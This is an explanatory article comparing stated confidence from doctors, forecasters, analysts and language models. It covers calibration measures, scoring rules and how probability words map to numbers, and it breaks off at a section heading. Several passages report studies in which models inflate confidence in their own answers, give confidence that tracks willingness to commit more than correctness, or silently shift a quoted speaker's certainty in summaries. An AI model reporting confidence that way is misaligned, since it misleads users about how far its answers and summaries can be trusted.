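# Can stated confidence mean the same thing for humans and different AI models?

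## What would it take for two statements of confidence to mean the same thing?

Stated confidence is what a person or AI model says, in words or numbers, about how likely an answer or forecast is to be right. Weather forecasters, doctors and intelligence analysts routinely state their confidence, and language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary text, do so when asked. Suppose a doctor studies a chest X-ray and says she is 80% sure that the patient has pneumonia. Two AI models given the same image also answer "pneumonia" with 80% confidence. A hospital that wants to average such opinions, or to follow the most confident one when they differ, has to treat the three figures as measures of the same thing. Whether it can do so depends on what 80% means for the doctor and for each model.

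### What a confidence statement is about

The doctor may be rating her own answer, in which case her 80% means that about four in five of the diagnoses she makes with this much confidence are right. Research on language models mostly uses this reading. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which compares ways of getting a confidence score out of a model, defines the score as how likely the model's own answer is to be correct. It also requires that the score and the mark for correctness refer to the same answer. A tester breaks this rule by asking how confident the model is in the reference answer when the model gave a different one.

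She might instead be giving the chance of an event, such as an 80% chance that the patient will be home within a week. For yes-or-no questions, this is equivalent to rating an answer, since a 30% chance of rain means 70% confidence in "no rain". With more than two outcomes, confidence in the best answer can be confused with confidence in the whole forecast. A football forecaster might put a home win at 45%, a draw at 30% and an away win at 25%. Her best answer is "home win", and she should be 45% confident in it, however well she knows the teams. If asked how confident she is in the forecast as a whole, she may well give a much higher number.

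*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked language models for a set of outcome probabilities and a separate rating of their overall confidence. The outcome the models considered most likely happened 49.8% of the time when the rating was lowest and 73.1% of the time when it was highest. The rating separated better forecasts from worse ones, but it was not a calibrated probability of being right, so a rating of 80 did not mean an 80% chance that the forecast was correct.

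Intelligence analysts report a third thing, the quality of the evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts to state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Analysts may not put the two in the same sentence. Likelihood and confidence are different quantities, because the same likelihood can rest on strong evidence or on none. Someone can give a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads, on excellent evidence, and also give 50% to the first of two drugs working better after reading nothing about either.

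Analysts have found it hard to keep the likelihood of a judgment separate from their confidence in the evidence for it. An analysis by the National Intelligence University, finished in 2019 and released in 2024, describes the two as "separate but not separable", because both depend on the same facts. An analyst can sensibly say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but not "almost certainly" with low confidence, because evidence that poor can't justify near certainty. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the judgment and letters for the sources, then dropped the experiment. The university found that analysts and their readers still confused likelihood and confidence four decades later. When an analyst who follows the rules writes "high confidence", the phrase describes the evidence, but when a language model returns "confidence: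 high" next to an answer, it is usually taken to describe how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Four senses of "the same"

Even when everyone is rating the same kind of thing, "the same confidence" can mean any of the following.

1. The same word stands for the same number. If the doctor and a model both say "very likely", both would translate it as, for instance, 80%.
2. The same number has the same hit rate. An agent's hit rate is the share of its answers that are right among those it gives at one level of confidence. Two agents' confidence is interchangeable when the same stated level has the same hit rate for both on the same kind of question.
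3. The report comes from the same kind of inner quantity, such as an estimate of the chance of being right, as opposed to a habit of speech or a willingness to stand by the answer.
4. The hearer takes it the same way, and lets 80% from a model count for as much as 80% from the doctor.

One of these can hold while another fails. Suppose the hospital looks up 100 old cases for each agent in which that agent said 80%. The doctor and model X were each right in 80 of their cases, and model Y was right in 62. All three give 80% when asked what number they mean by "very likely", yet Y's hit rate is 18 points lower than that. X and the doctor have the same hit rate, though X may have reached its number by a process unlike anything in the doctor's mind. If a patient accepts the doctor's 80% but lowers X's to 60%, the patient is treating two equally reliable statements as unequal. A patient who takes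 all three at face value overestimates Y's reliability.

There is some evidence for the worry about inner quantities. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and only then decide whether to show the answer to an (imaginary) user or reply "I don't know". In most tests, the confidence rating predicted that decision clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that the rating is mainly a sign of readiness to commit. Such a rating could still have good hit rates if models happen to commit at the right frequency. But it would be a weaker reason to trust them on unfamiliar questions, where readiness to commit may not match the chance of being right. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result about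 a different signal. In simple perceptual and memory tasks, the gap between a model's internal scores for the possible answers behaved as a standard theory of decision confidence predicts. However, the confidence a model states may not reflect this internal gap.

### Measuring confidence

Interchangeability is the easiest sense to test because it requires only a record of stated confidence and outcomes. For an agent that gives n answers, pᵢ is the confidence it states in its i-th answer, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

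Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and hit rate: of the answers given at 80%, 80% are right. An agent is overconfident if its average stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. To put one number on miscalibration, researchers sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and hit rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. The result is the expected calibration error:

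ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ n) × |hit rate in band − average confidence in band|

Zero is perfect. The value depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the bands, so small differences between published figures mean little.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the order matters, so an agent that halved all its confidence numbers would keep the same AUROC. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets 30% of its answers right and reports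 30% confidence on every one. The model's calibration error is close to zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are right.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The score runs from 0, for certainty that is always right, to 1, for certainty that is always wrong, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence in language models, notes that a model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence can expect to score 0.1875. The measure comes from Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he added up the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

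A model's stated confidence can help identify the problems it is more likely to solve even when the percentages are far too high. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of solving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with its results. The average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine, or 10.3%. It solved three of the eight problems to which it gave chances between 80% and 89%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. However, the AUROC was 0.714, so the problems it solved tended to be ones it had rated higher. A mathematician could therefore use the stated chances to choose which conjecture to give the model first.

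### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose it rains on 60 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 60% every day. Forecaster B says 90% on 60 of the days, and it rains on 54 of them. On the other 40 days, B says 15%, and it rains on 6 of them. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, because 60 out of 100 is 60%, 54 out of 60 is 90%, and 6 out of 40 is 15%.

A's Brier score is 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24. For B, the 54 wet days at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the 6 dry ones 0.81 each, for a total of 5.4. The 6 wet days at 15% contribute 0.7225 each and the 34 dry ones 0.0225 each, for a total of 5.1. Dividing the sum, 10.5, by 100 days gives 0.105. When stated confidence p equals the hit rate, the average squared error at that level is simply p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. A calibrated forecaster can therefore lower the score only by finding days that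 justify more extreme forecasts.

Suppose a café owner brings in her outdoor tables whenever rain is forecast as more likely than not. If she listens to A, she brings them in on all 100 days, 40 of them unnecessarily. If she listens to B, she brings them in on 60 days, 6 of them unnecessarily, and it rains on 6 of the 40 days she leaves them out, so she makes 12 mistakes instead of 40. Equally calibrated forecasters deserve equal trust when they state the same number, such as 60%, but their forecasts can still differ in how informative they are. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because the useful ones are mostly those near the extremes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this concentration of the forecasts sharpness, and describe the forecaster's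 goal as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

Some philosophers go further and consider calibration a poor measure of belief altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cite James M. Joyce's objection that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another that is closer to the truth in every instance. For example, a third forecaster, C, might say 70% on each of the 60 wet days and 50% on each of the 40 dry ones. C's forecast is closer to the truth than A's every day, because it is higher when it rains and lower when it doesn't. Yet C is badly calibrated, since it rains on all of the days C gives 70% and none of the days C gives 50%.

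| Forecaster | Says | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% every day | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% on 60 days, 15% on 40 days | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 |
| C | 70% on wet days, 50% on dry days | 0.38 | 1 | 0.154 |

Anyone who knows C's record can read "70%" as "rain" and "50%" as "dry" and always be right. Replacing an agent's stated confidence levels with its measured hit rates in this way is called recalibration. It can correct C's forecasts but can't improve A's, because A says the same thing every day.

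### Calibration belongs to an agent and a set of questions

Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events. An agent is therefore calibrated only on some set of questions, and two agents' confidence statements are interchangeable only on some set of questions. Suppose models V and W each give 80% confidence on 200 diagnoses, half of common illnesses and half of rare ones. V is right in 80 of the 100 common cases and 80 of the 100 rare ones, while W is right in 95 and 65. Both are right in 160 of the 200 cases, so their 80% statements are interchangeable on this mixture. In a clinic for rare diseases, however, W would be right in only 65% of the cases where it gives 80%.

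Real models shift like this. Grimbly put the same exam questions to seven language models in English and in 16 African languages. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71 in English but 0.54 in the African languages, barely better than guessing. The AUROC of another signal, the probability that a model's output layer gives to its answer, fell from 0.82 to 0.60. Whether this second signal was better calibrated in English depended on which English questions Grimbly counted. With all of them included, the expected calibration error was 0.19 higher in the African languages. It was 0.09 lower in the African languages when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, because the models answered many hard English questions confidently and wrongly.

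Brier scores are no easier to compare across settings. In a town where it rains on 10% of days, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09. Forecaster A, who is equally unable to tell one day from another, scores 0.24 because the weather in A's town is less predictable. This is why Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

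The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes Bas van Fraassen's definition of treating someone as an expert on a family of propositions. For every proposition A in the family, your probability for A, given that the expert's probability for A is x, is also x. If you treat the local forecaster as an expert on rain and she gives it a 10% chance, you do too. Because the definition covers only that family, you can defer to her about rain without deferring to her about pneumonia. Whether a human expert's track record justifies this deference is a separate, empirical question.

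All such checks are limited in practice because we can observe whether a patient has pneumonia, but not whether her chance of having it was 80%. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial cases, which a program generates from rules that fix the exact probability of each. The exact probabilities are not known for real-world data, so checks on them have to use hit rates over large groups of cases. An agent whose true hit rate is 80% will usually get between 72 and 88 of 100 answers right, so the hospital's finding that the doctor and model X tied at 80 is weaker evidence than it looks that their true hit rates are the same.

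### Bets and scoring rules

A hit rate describes a long record, but the best-known shared interpretation of a single statement of confidence comes from betting. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1951) measured a person's degree of belief by the bet that the person would accept "under proper circumstances". If a ticket pays one dollar when the diagnosis is pneumonia and nothing otherwise, an agent whose probability of pneumonia is 80% regards 80 cents as the fair price and is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. This measure doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so it applies to both the doctor and the models. An agent that prices "pneumonia" at 60 cents and "not pneumonia" at 60 cents will pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return one dollar. Philosophers call such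 a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and an agent avoids it by setting prices that follow the rules of probability.

The bet defines what an agent's stated confidence means, but not how accurate it is. De Finetti explicitly meant the speaker's actual belief, rational or not, so two agents can sincerely name 80 cents as their fair price for a bet that pays $1 and still differ greatly in how often they are right.

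A bet measures an agent's confidence only under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the agent must have exactly one fair price for the bet and no reason to misrepresent it. The prize must be worth the same to whoever bets, though a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The bet also must not change the event, as a large bet on sleeping well tonight might by keeping the bettor awake. Language models may not have a single fair price. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models give an answer more confidence when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 in the user's version and as high as 60% in the model's, and it is hard to say which figure would be the model's price.

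Scoring rules do the work of a bet without anyone having to trade. Suppose an agent believes that its answer has a chance q of being right, and reports p. The Brier score it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. An agent that believes 80% expects a penalty of 0.16 if it says so and 0.20 if it claims certainty. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule strictly proper when, as here, the honest report is the only one with the best expected score. Many rules that look reasonable are not strictly proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome, the same agent does best by exaggerating, because it expects a penalty of 0.32 if it is honest and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

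Brier wanted this protection against forecasters who game the system, and wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". But forecasters can report their confidence honestly and still misjudge how reliable it is. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more.

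The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about the score. If it also gains k for each unit of confidence it expresses, because clients like a confident adviser, its best report becomes q + k/2. With k = 0.2, an agent that believes 70% says 80%, the same report as an agent that believes 80% and has no side benefit. Doctors have side benefits and penalties of this kind, including blame for a missed pneumonia. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is training. *ConfidenceBench* recommends the Brier score because it aligns incentives with honest reporting, which is true for an agent trying to minimize the score. But a finished model's reports were shaped by its training, before the benchmark scored them, and that training may have rewarded accurate confidence, sounding sure, or neither.

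## Do "likely" and "unlikely" stand for the same numbers?

Bets and scoring rules need numbers, but doctors, analysts and chatbots often express their confidence in words. Whether an agent's "likely" is too confident depends on what number the word stands for, and even people who share a language and a profession disagree about that.

### How people read probability words

Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes finding that his CIA colleagues meant different odds by the same phrase. In March 1951 they and Kent warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds they had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. The lowest answer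 was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

Kent and another analyst tried to tie the words to numbers. They began with 11 phrases, but cut the list to five because they decided that neither the evidence nor the reader could support such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each give or take 5 to 12 points. "Likely" was a synonym of "probable", and "unlikely" of "probably not". Kent did not quite keep to the list himself. In his note to readers, he explained "unlikely" as about one chance in four. Some colleagues objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss the intended number anyway. According to a later introduction to the essay, Kent's efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail", although the ODNI standards that US analysts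 now follow include a similar table.

Kent had the most trouble with the word "possible" because it has two meanings. It can describe anything that is neither certain nor impossible, such as any given horse winning a ten-horse race, however small its chance. In ordinary speech it can also mean that something has a low chance, perhaps below 20% or 40%. Readers must pick a meaning before they can turn "possible" into a number, and the broad meaning doesn't correspond to any particular number. Kent wanted analysts to use the word only for events whose chances they could not estimate.

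Later surveys also found that people agree on some of these expressions much more than others. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey from that time, which showed general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. Mosteller and Youtz's *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990) collected the average ratings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly from study to study, but "possible" meant distinctly different things to different people. Some readers put it near zero and others near 50%, so its average describes few of them.

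Individuals can disagree a lot even when the averages are stable. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the report writers meant. The average best estimate was 73% for "likely", with a standard deviation of 13 points, and 29% for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 21 points. If the estimates roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of readers put "likely" below 60% or above 86%, and about a third put "unlikely" below 8% or above 50%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that estimates for negative words may vary more because people pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, and so get less practice at judging what is unlikely.

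The experiment also tested whether giving readers the official definitions helps. Each reader gave a lowest and highest probability, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. Readers who saw only the words averaged 32%. A link to the table of definitions raised the average to only 39%, partly because fewer than half of the readers with the link clicked on it. Putting the numbers in brackets after the word raised it to 66%.

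Official definitions also differ. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" under US intelligence standards but not under those of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

| Source | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | 20–40% | 63–87% |
| US intelligence standards | 20–45% | 55–80% |
| IPCC | below 33% | above 66% |
| Average reader in Wintle and colleagues, words shown without a sentence | 22% | 75% |

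The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several surveys of the literature suggesting that individuals interpret words like "likely" consistently over time but differently from one another. If each person's meanings were fixed, a listener could learn what number a speaker means by each word. But the review also cites studies in which the same person reads the same word differently depending on context, including how common the event is. A doctor's "likely" might therefore mean one thing for a cold and another for a rare cancer.

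### What current models do with the same words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) is the broadest comparison of models so far. It covers 19 models, from small open ones such as Llama-3-8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers took 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked each model ten times per expression for the probability it describes, as a whole number from 0 to 100. They used the averages from Mosteller and Youtz as the human benchmark.

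The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly at 0, 50 and 100. The largest gap was at "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with one another most on this word. A reader who takes "possible" to mean "it could go either way" would also place it level with "even chance".

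Most of the other words also came out higher for the models than for people. Petridis and colleagues stress negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" in their abstract, but the evidence that the shift is larger for these words is weak. Under the basic prompt, the upward shift was on average 2.1 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, a borderline result (p = 0.05), and the median difference was only 0.9 points. When the models also had to explain their answers, the difference was no longer significant. Petridis and colleagues call it "suggestive rather than established". The evidence that both kinds of word shifted upward is much stronger.

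Adding up pairs of opposites shows the size of the shift. If "likely" were as far above 50% as "unlikely" is below it, the two would add up to 100%. People's averages add up to less because most positive words are closer to 50% than their negative opposites, as Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*. For example, "likely" at 70% and "unlikely" at 15% add up to 85%.

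| Pair | Sum for people (Mosteller and Youtz) | Sum for 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |

The numbers models give for "unlikely" and "likely" average about 5 points higher than people's, or 10.7 points for the two words combined. For "very unlikely" and "very likely", the gap averages between 1 and 2 points. Both gaps are small compared with the differences between individual readers.

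Even this gap may partly reflect the age of the benchmark, which dates from 1990 or earlier, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge. When Wintle and colleagues asked participants what "unlikely" and "likely" meant outside any sentence, the answers averaged 22 and 75. Their sum, 97, is slightly higher than the sum for the models. Most of those participants had been offered the official definitions earlier in the survey, though the researchers found no sign that this changed their answers. To determine whether current models assign higher numbers to these two words than current readers do, researchers would need to survey people again, using the same words and instructions the models received.

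Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent across repeated trials but increased the differences between models. It also produced some strange errors. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, sometimes gave "impossible" a number near 0, sometimes 50, and at least once 90, after misreading the direction of the scale. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" 1%, because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would appear in ordinary writing. Several stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became more variable only on "possible", perhaps because explaining their reasoning led them to a different meaning of the word each time.

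### From number to word and back

A model might interpret a probability word differently from how it uses it. For example, it might read "likely" as 75% but write it for anything above 50%. Petridis and colleagues therefore ran a round-trip test. They gave each model a number, such as 43, and asked for a word or phrase describing that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If 43 became "somewhat unlikely" and that phrase became 35, the error was 8 points. Each model completed 150 round trips.

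GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, 4.5 points, and Llama-3-8B had the largest, 27.7. A model that always ended on 50 would have an average error of about 25 points, because numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100 are on average 25 points away from 50. Llama-3-8B, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-5.4-nano all did worse than that.

Some error is unavoidable, because no one has a separate phrase for each of 101 numbers. If a model's final answers include only k different numbers, each must cover a stretch of the scale 100/k wide. The average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers and Llama-3-8B used 12, which gives minimums of 1.7 and 2.1 points. Llama-3-8B's large error therefore did not come from a small vocabulary.

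Size seems to matter more than version. GPT-5 had an error of 4.6 points, GPT-5.4-mini 9.0 and GPT-5.4-nano 26.8, while the full-size releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 all had errors between 4.5 and 7.2. For the larger models, a probability word means roughly the same thing in both directions, so a reader who knew which number a model attaches to each word could recover the model's number to within a few points. The smallest models have hardly any consistent match between words and numbers.

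The test doesn't show whether a model uses words like "unlikely" the way people or other models do. A model that turned 80 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" back into 80 would get a perfect score but mislead human readers.

### Why an earlier study found larger gaps

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models with 123 people on 17 expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely". These figures come from the preprint. The study later appeared in *npj Complexity*, and a University of Southern California article by Ballon, *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, gives the count as 13 of 17. It reports that "likely" means a probability of about two-thirds to people and four-fifths to GPT-4.

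The findings are similar and differ mainly in how the researchers measured and described the gap. GPT-4's median matched the human median exactly for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", so the model and humans again agreed at the middle and top of the scale. "Likely" was again higher for the model.

For each word, Tang and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test to check whether one group's answers tended to be higher than the other's. This test can find a statistically significant difference even when the gap is small, if the answers are consistent enough. GPT-3.5 differed significantly on "probable", for example, with medians only 5 points apart. Petridis and colleagues instead judged how closely the average curve for 19 models followed the human curve. A 5-point shift can therefore count as a failure under the first method and as close agreement under the second.

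The human benchmarks differ too. One is a set of averages from 20 older studies, and the other is a single online survey whose participants may not represent the wider public. The two studies also have no models in common, and their models belong to different generations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already old when Petridis and colleagues ran their tests. Newer models' numbers might therefore be closer to people's, although GPT-3.5 matched people better than GPT-4 did. "Possible", the word with the largest gap in the 2026 study, was not among the 17.

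Context may matter most. Petridis and colleagues asked about bare words. Tang and colleagues put each phrase into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked the model for its own estimate of the launch's probability. People had rated the phrases without these sentences in an earlier survey. Some of the sentences describe things that are usually true, so an answer of 80% for "The museum likely gets crowded on weekends" may reflect information about museums as well as the model's interpretation of "likely". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) suggests another explanation, which the study did not test: models average over conflicting uses of a word in their training text.

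The 2026 study deserves more weight for judging present-day models because it covers more of them and tests the words on their own. It is weaker evidence about real conversations, where the words always appear in sentences, and it used only one wording of its basic instruction.

### When a model's own knowledge gets in the way

A summary of someone else's report should keep that person's level of confidence, whatever the summarizer thinks. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can separate a speaker's confidence from their own. It used sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable rain was from Sonia's point of view. In the first round, the statements were about things nobody could know, such as how many pets a stranger's boss has. The study covered 14 expressions,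 94 people and ten models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.

On these neutral statements, the better models were closer to the typical human reading than individual people were. Participants answered in steps of 5 points, and one person's answer matched another randomly chosen person's only 17.6% of the time, while GPT-4's matched a random person's 24.4% of the time. Always giving the most popular answer for each word would have scored 27.6%. Models can score higher than individuals because their answers vary much less and stay close to the most common human choice. A model can therefore estimate well how people read a word on average while understating how much they disagree.

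In the second round, the statements were general knowledge, half true and half false. The speaker used the same words for both, so estimates of the speaker's confidence should have been the same too. But the six best models rated the speaker's confidence 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect. With 400 more statements from school science questions, the gap ranged from 5.9 to 17.3 points for nine of the ten models.

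Belem and colleagues saw the same thing when they asked ChatGPT for headlines. When a text said scientists found it "probable" that humans are the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. When a text with the same structure was about vaccines and autism, it wrote of a "possible link". Most readers would welcome the caution in the second headline, but a model that adjusts a speaker's confidence without saying so mixes its own estimate with the speaker's, and the reader can't separate them. In a hospital, a doctor's "probable pneumonia" could reach a colleague as "possible pneumonia" because the summarizing model rated pneumonia less likely than the doctor did. Nobody has yet shown whether the newest models still do this to the same degree.

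### The language of the prompt

The same model can also give a phrase different numbers in different languages. Tang and colleagues translated their short sentences into Chinese and gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The numbers for most phrases changed little, but the median for "highly likely" changed by 10 points in both models. For "we doubt", it changed by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, also differed by 40 points from the survey of English speakers on that phrase.

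A difference of 65 points looks more like a change in meaning than a change in confidence. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", so "we doubt it will rain" may become "we suspect it will rain". If so, the models may have read the Chinese sentence correctly. The study had no Chinese-speaking participants for comparison, and Belem and colleagues point out that people may also interpret "probable" and "very likely" differently in the two languages. The experiment shows that we can't assume a translated probability word keeps its number, but it doesn't show whether the models or the languages are responsible.

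### Treating a phrase as a range

Most of these comparisons reduce a word to a single number, but no single number captures how people use it. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) propose treating each phrase as a probability distribution, a curve that shows how well each number from 0 to 100% fits the phrase. For example, they represent "maybe" by Beta(2, 2), a symmetrical curve that peaks at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a group of radiologists, they fitted the curves to a survey of how radiologists understand such phrases.

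This changes how one measures calibration. An answer marked "maybe" no longer falls into a single band of confidence but counts partly towards several, according to the curve. With five equal bands, Beta(2, 2) puts 30% of the answer in the middle band, 25% in each of the bands next to it and 10% in each of the outer ones. If wᵢ is the share of the i-th answer that falls in a band, and yᵢ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

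hit rate in band = Σ wᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

When every phrase stands for exactly one number, each share is 0 or 1 and the formula gives the ordinary hit rate.

The method can also recommend changes in wording. For edema, a build-up of fluid, it recommended replacing some of the radiologists' uses of "present" and "likely" with "may". Doctors can follow this more easily than an instruction to subtract 12 percentage points from a probability they never stated.

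A survey curve combines the range of probabilities one person means by a phrase with disagreement between people. One radiologist may use "likely" for anything between 60% and 90%, while in another department half the staff mean 65% and the other half 85%. The curves might look similar, but in the second department it would help a lot to know who wrote the report. The choice of curves also matters. Wang and colleagues found that language models were better calibrated with phrases and curves proposed by GPT-4o than with those from a survey of people. But a patient reading a model's answer will understand the phrase as people do.

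### Shared words, different accuracy

Agents that mean the same number by a word can still have different hit rates, as the doctor and model Y did. In their main tests of language models, Wang and colleagues had every model choose from the same 12 phrases and assigned each phrase one fixed curve, so its meaning was the same for all the models. On a set of science exam questions, the expected calibration error was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.17 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o's error rose to 0.22 on questions that invite common misconceptions. The radiologists also shared one set of curves, but their calibration varied by person and by medical condition. They tended to be underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infections.

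Two people can also mean different numbers by the same word and both be perfectly calibrated. Suppose one doctor writes "likely" when she is 65% sure, another writes it when he is 80% sure, and each is right exactly that often. If a hospital pools their reports without names, "likely" will be right somewhere between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on who wrote more of them. If it keeps the names, it can recalibrate each doctor's "likely" separately without asking what number they had in mind.

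## Do people, including experts, mean the same thing by the same number?

If the hospital's doctors gave percentages instead of words, their colleagues wouldn't have to guess what number "likely" meant. But when two doctors each say 80%, one could still be right more often than the other. People have their own habits in using a confidence scale, and experts' track records vary widely by field.

### Personal habits on the scale

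Some people rarely state a confidence above 80%, while others rarely go below it. Ais, Sigman and colleagues (2016), in *Individual consistency in the accuracy and distribution of confidence judgments*, studied these habits by having people do four simple perceptual tasks on different days and rate their confidence in their answers. Each person's ratings on a given task had almost the same distribution from day to day, a pattern the researchers call a "subjective fingerprint". Each person's distributions were also very similar across tasks that had a similar structure but used different senses. The average of a set of ratings was the best clue to who had produced it.

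How well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones was unrelated to the average or spread of their ratings, and was only modestly consistent from one task to another. People who gave higher ratings on average also tended to score higher on a standard optimism questionnaire.

Habits like these can give the same number different hit rates, even when two people know equally much. Suppose Ana and Ben take the same test, half easy and half hard, and both get 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right. Ana says she is 80% confident on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones, while Ben says 95% and 80%. They tell easy from hard equally well, and both have an AUROC of 0.70. But when they say 80%, Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben 60%.

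In *Partitioning the sources of recognition confidence*, Kantner and Dobbins (2019) reanalyzed three memory experiments to estimate how much such habits matter. People had judged whether each item was old (they had seen it before) or new, and rated their confidence. For "old" answers, the person's identity predicted the confidence rating at least as well as the answer's accuracy did. For "new" answers, identity was a substantially better predictor. Kantner and Dobbins conclude that confidence is of limited use for predicting accuracy when each person gives only one or a few responses. A witness who picks a face from a single line-up gives only one. Percentages may leave less room for private interpretation than these ratings, since people's answers also depend on the scale they are given, but Ana and Ben were both using percentages.

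### How many answers it takes to learn someone's habits

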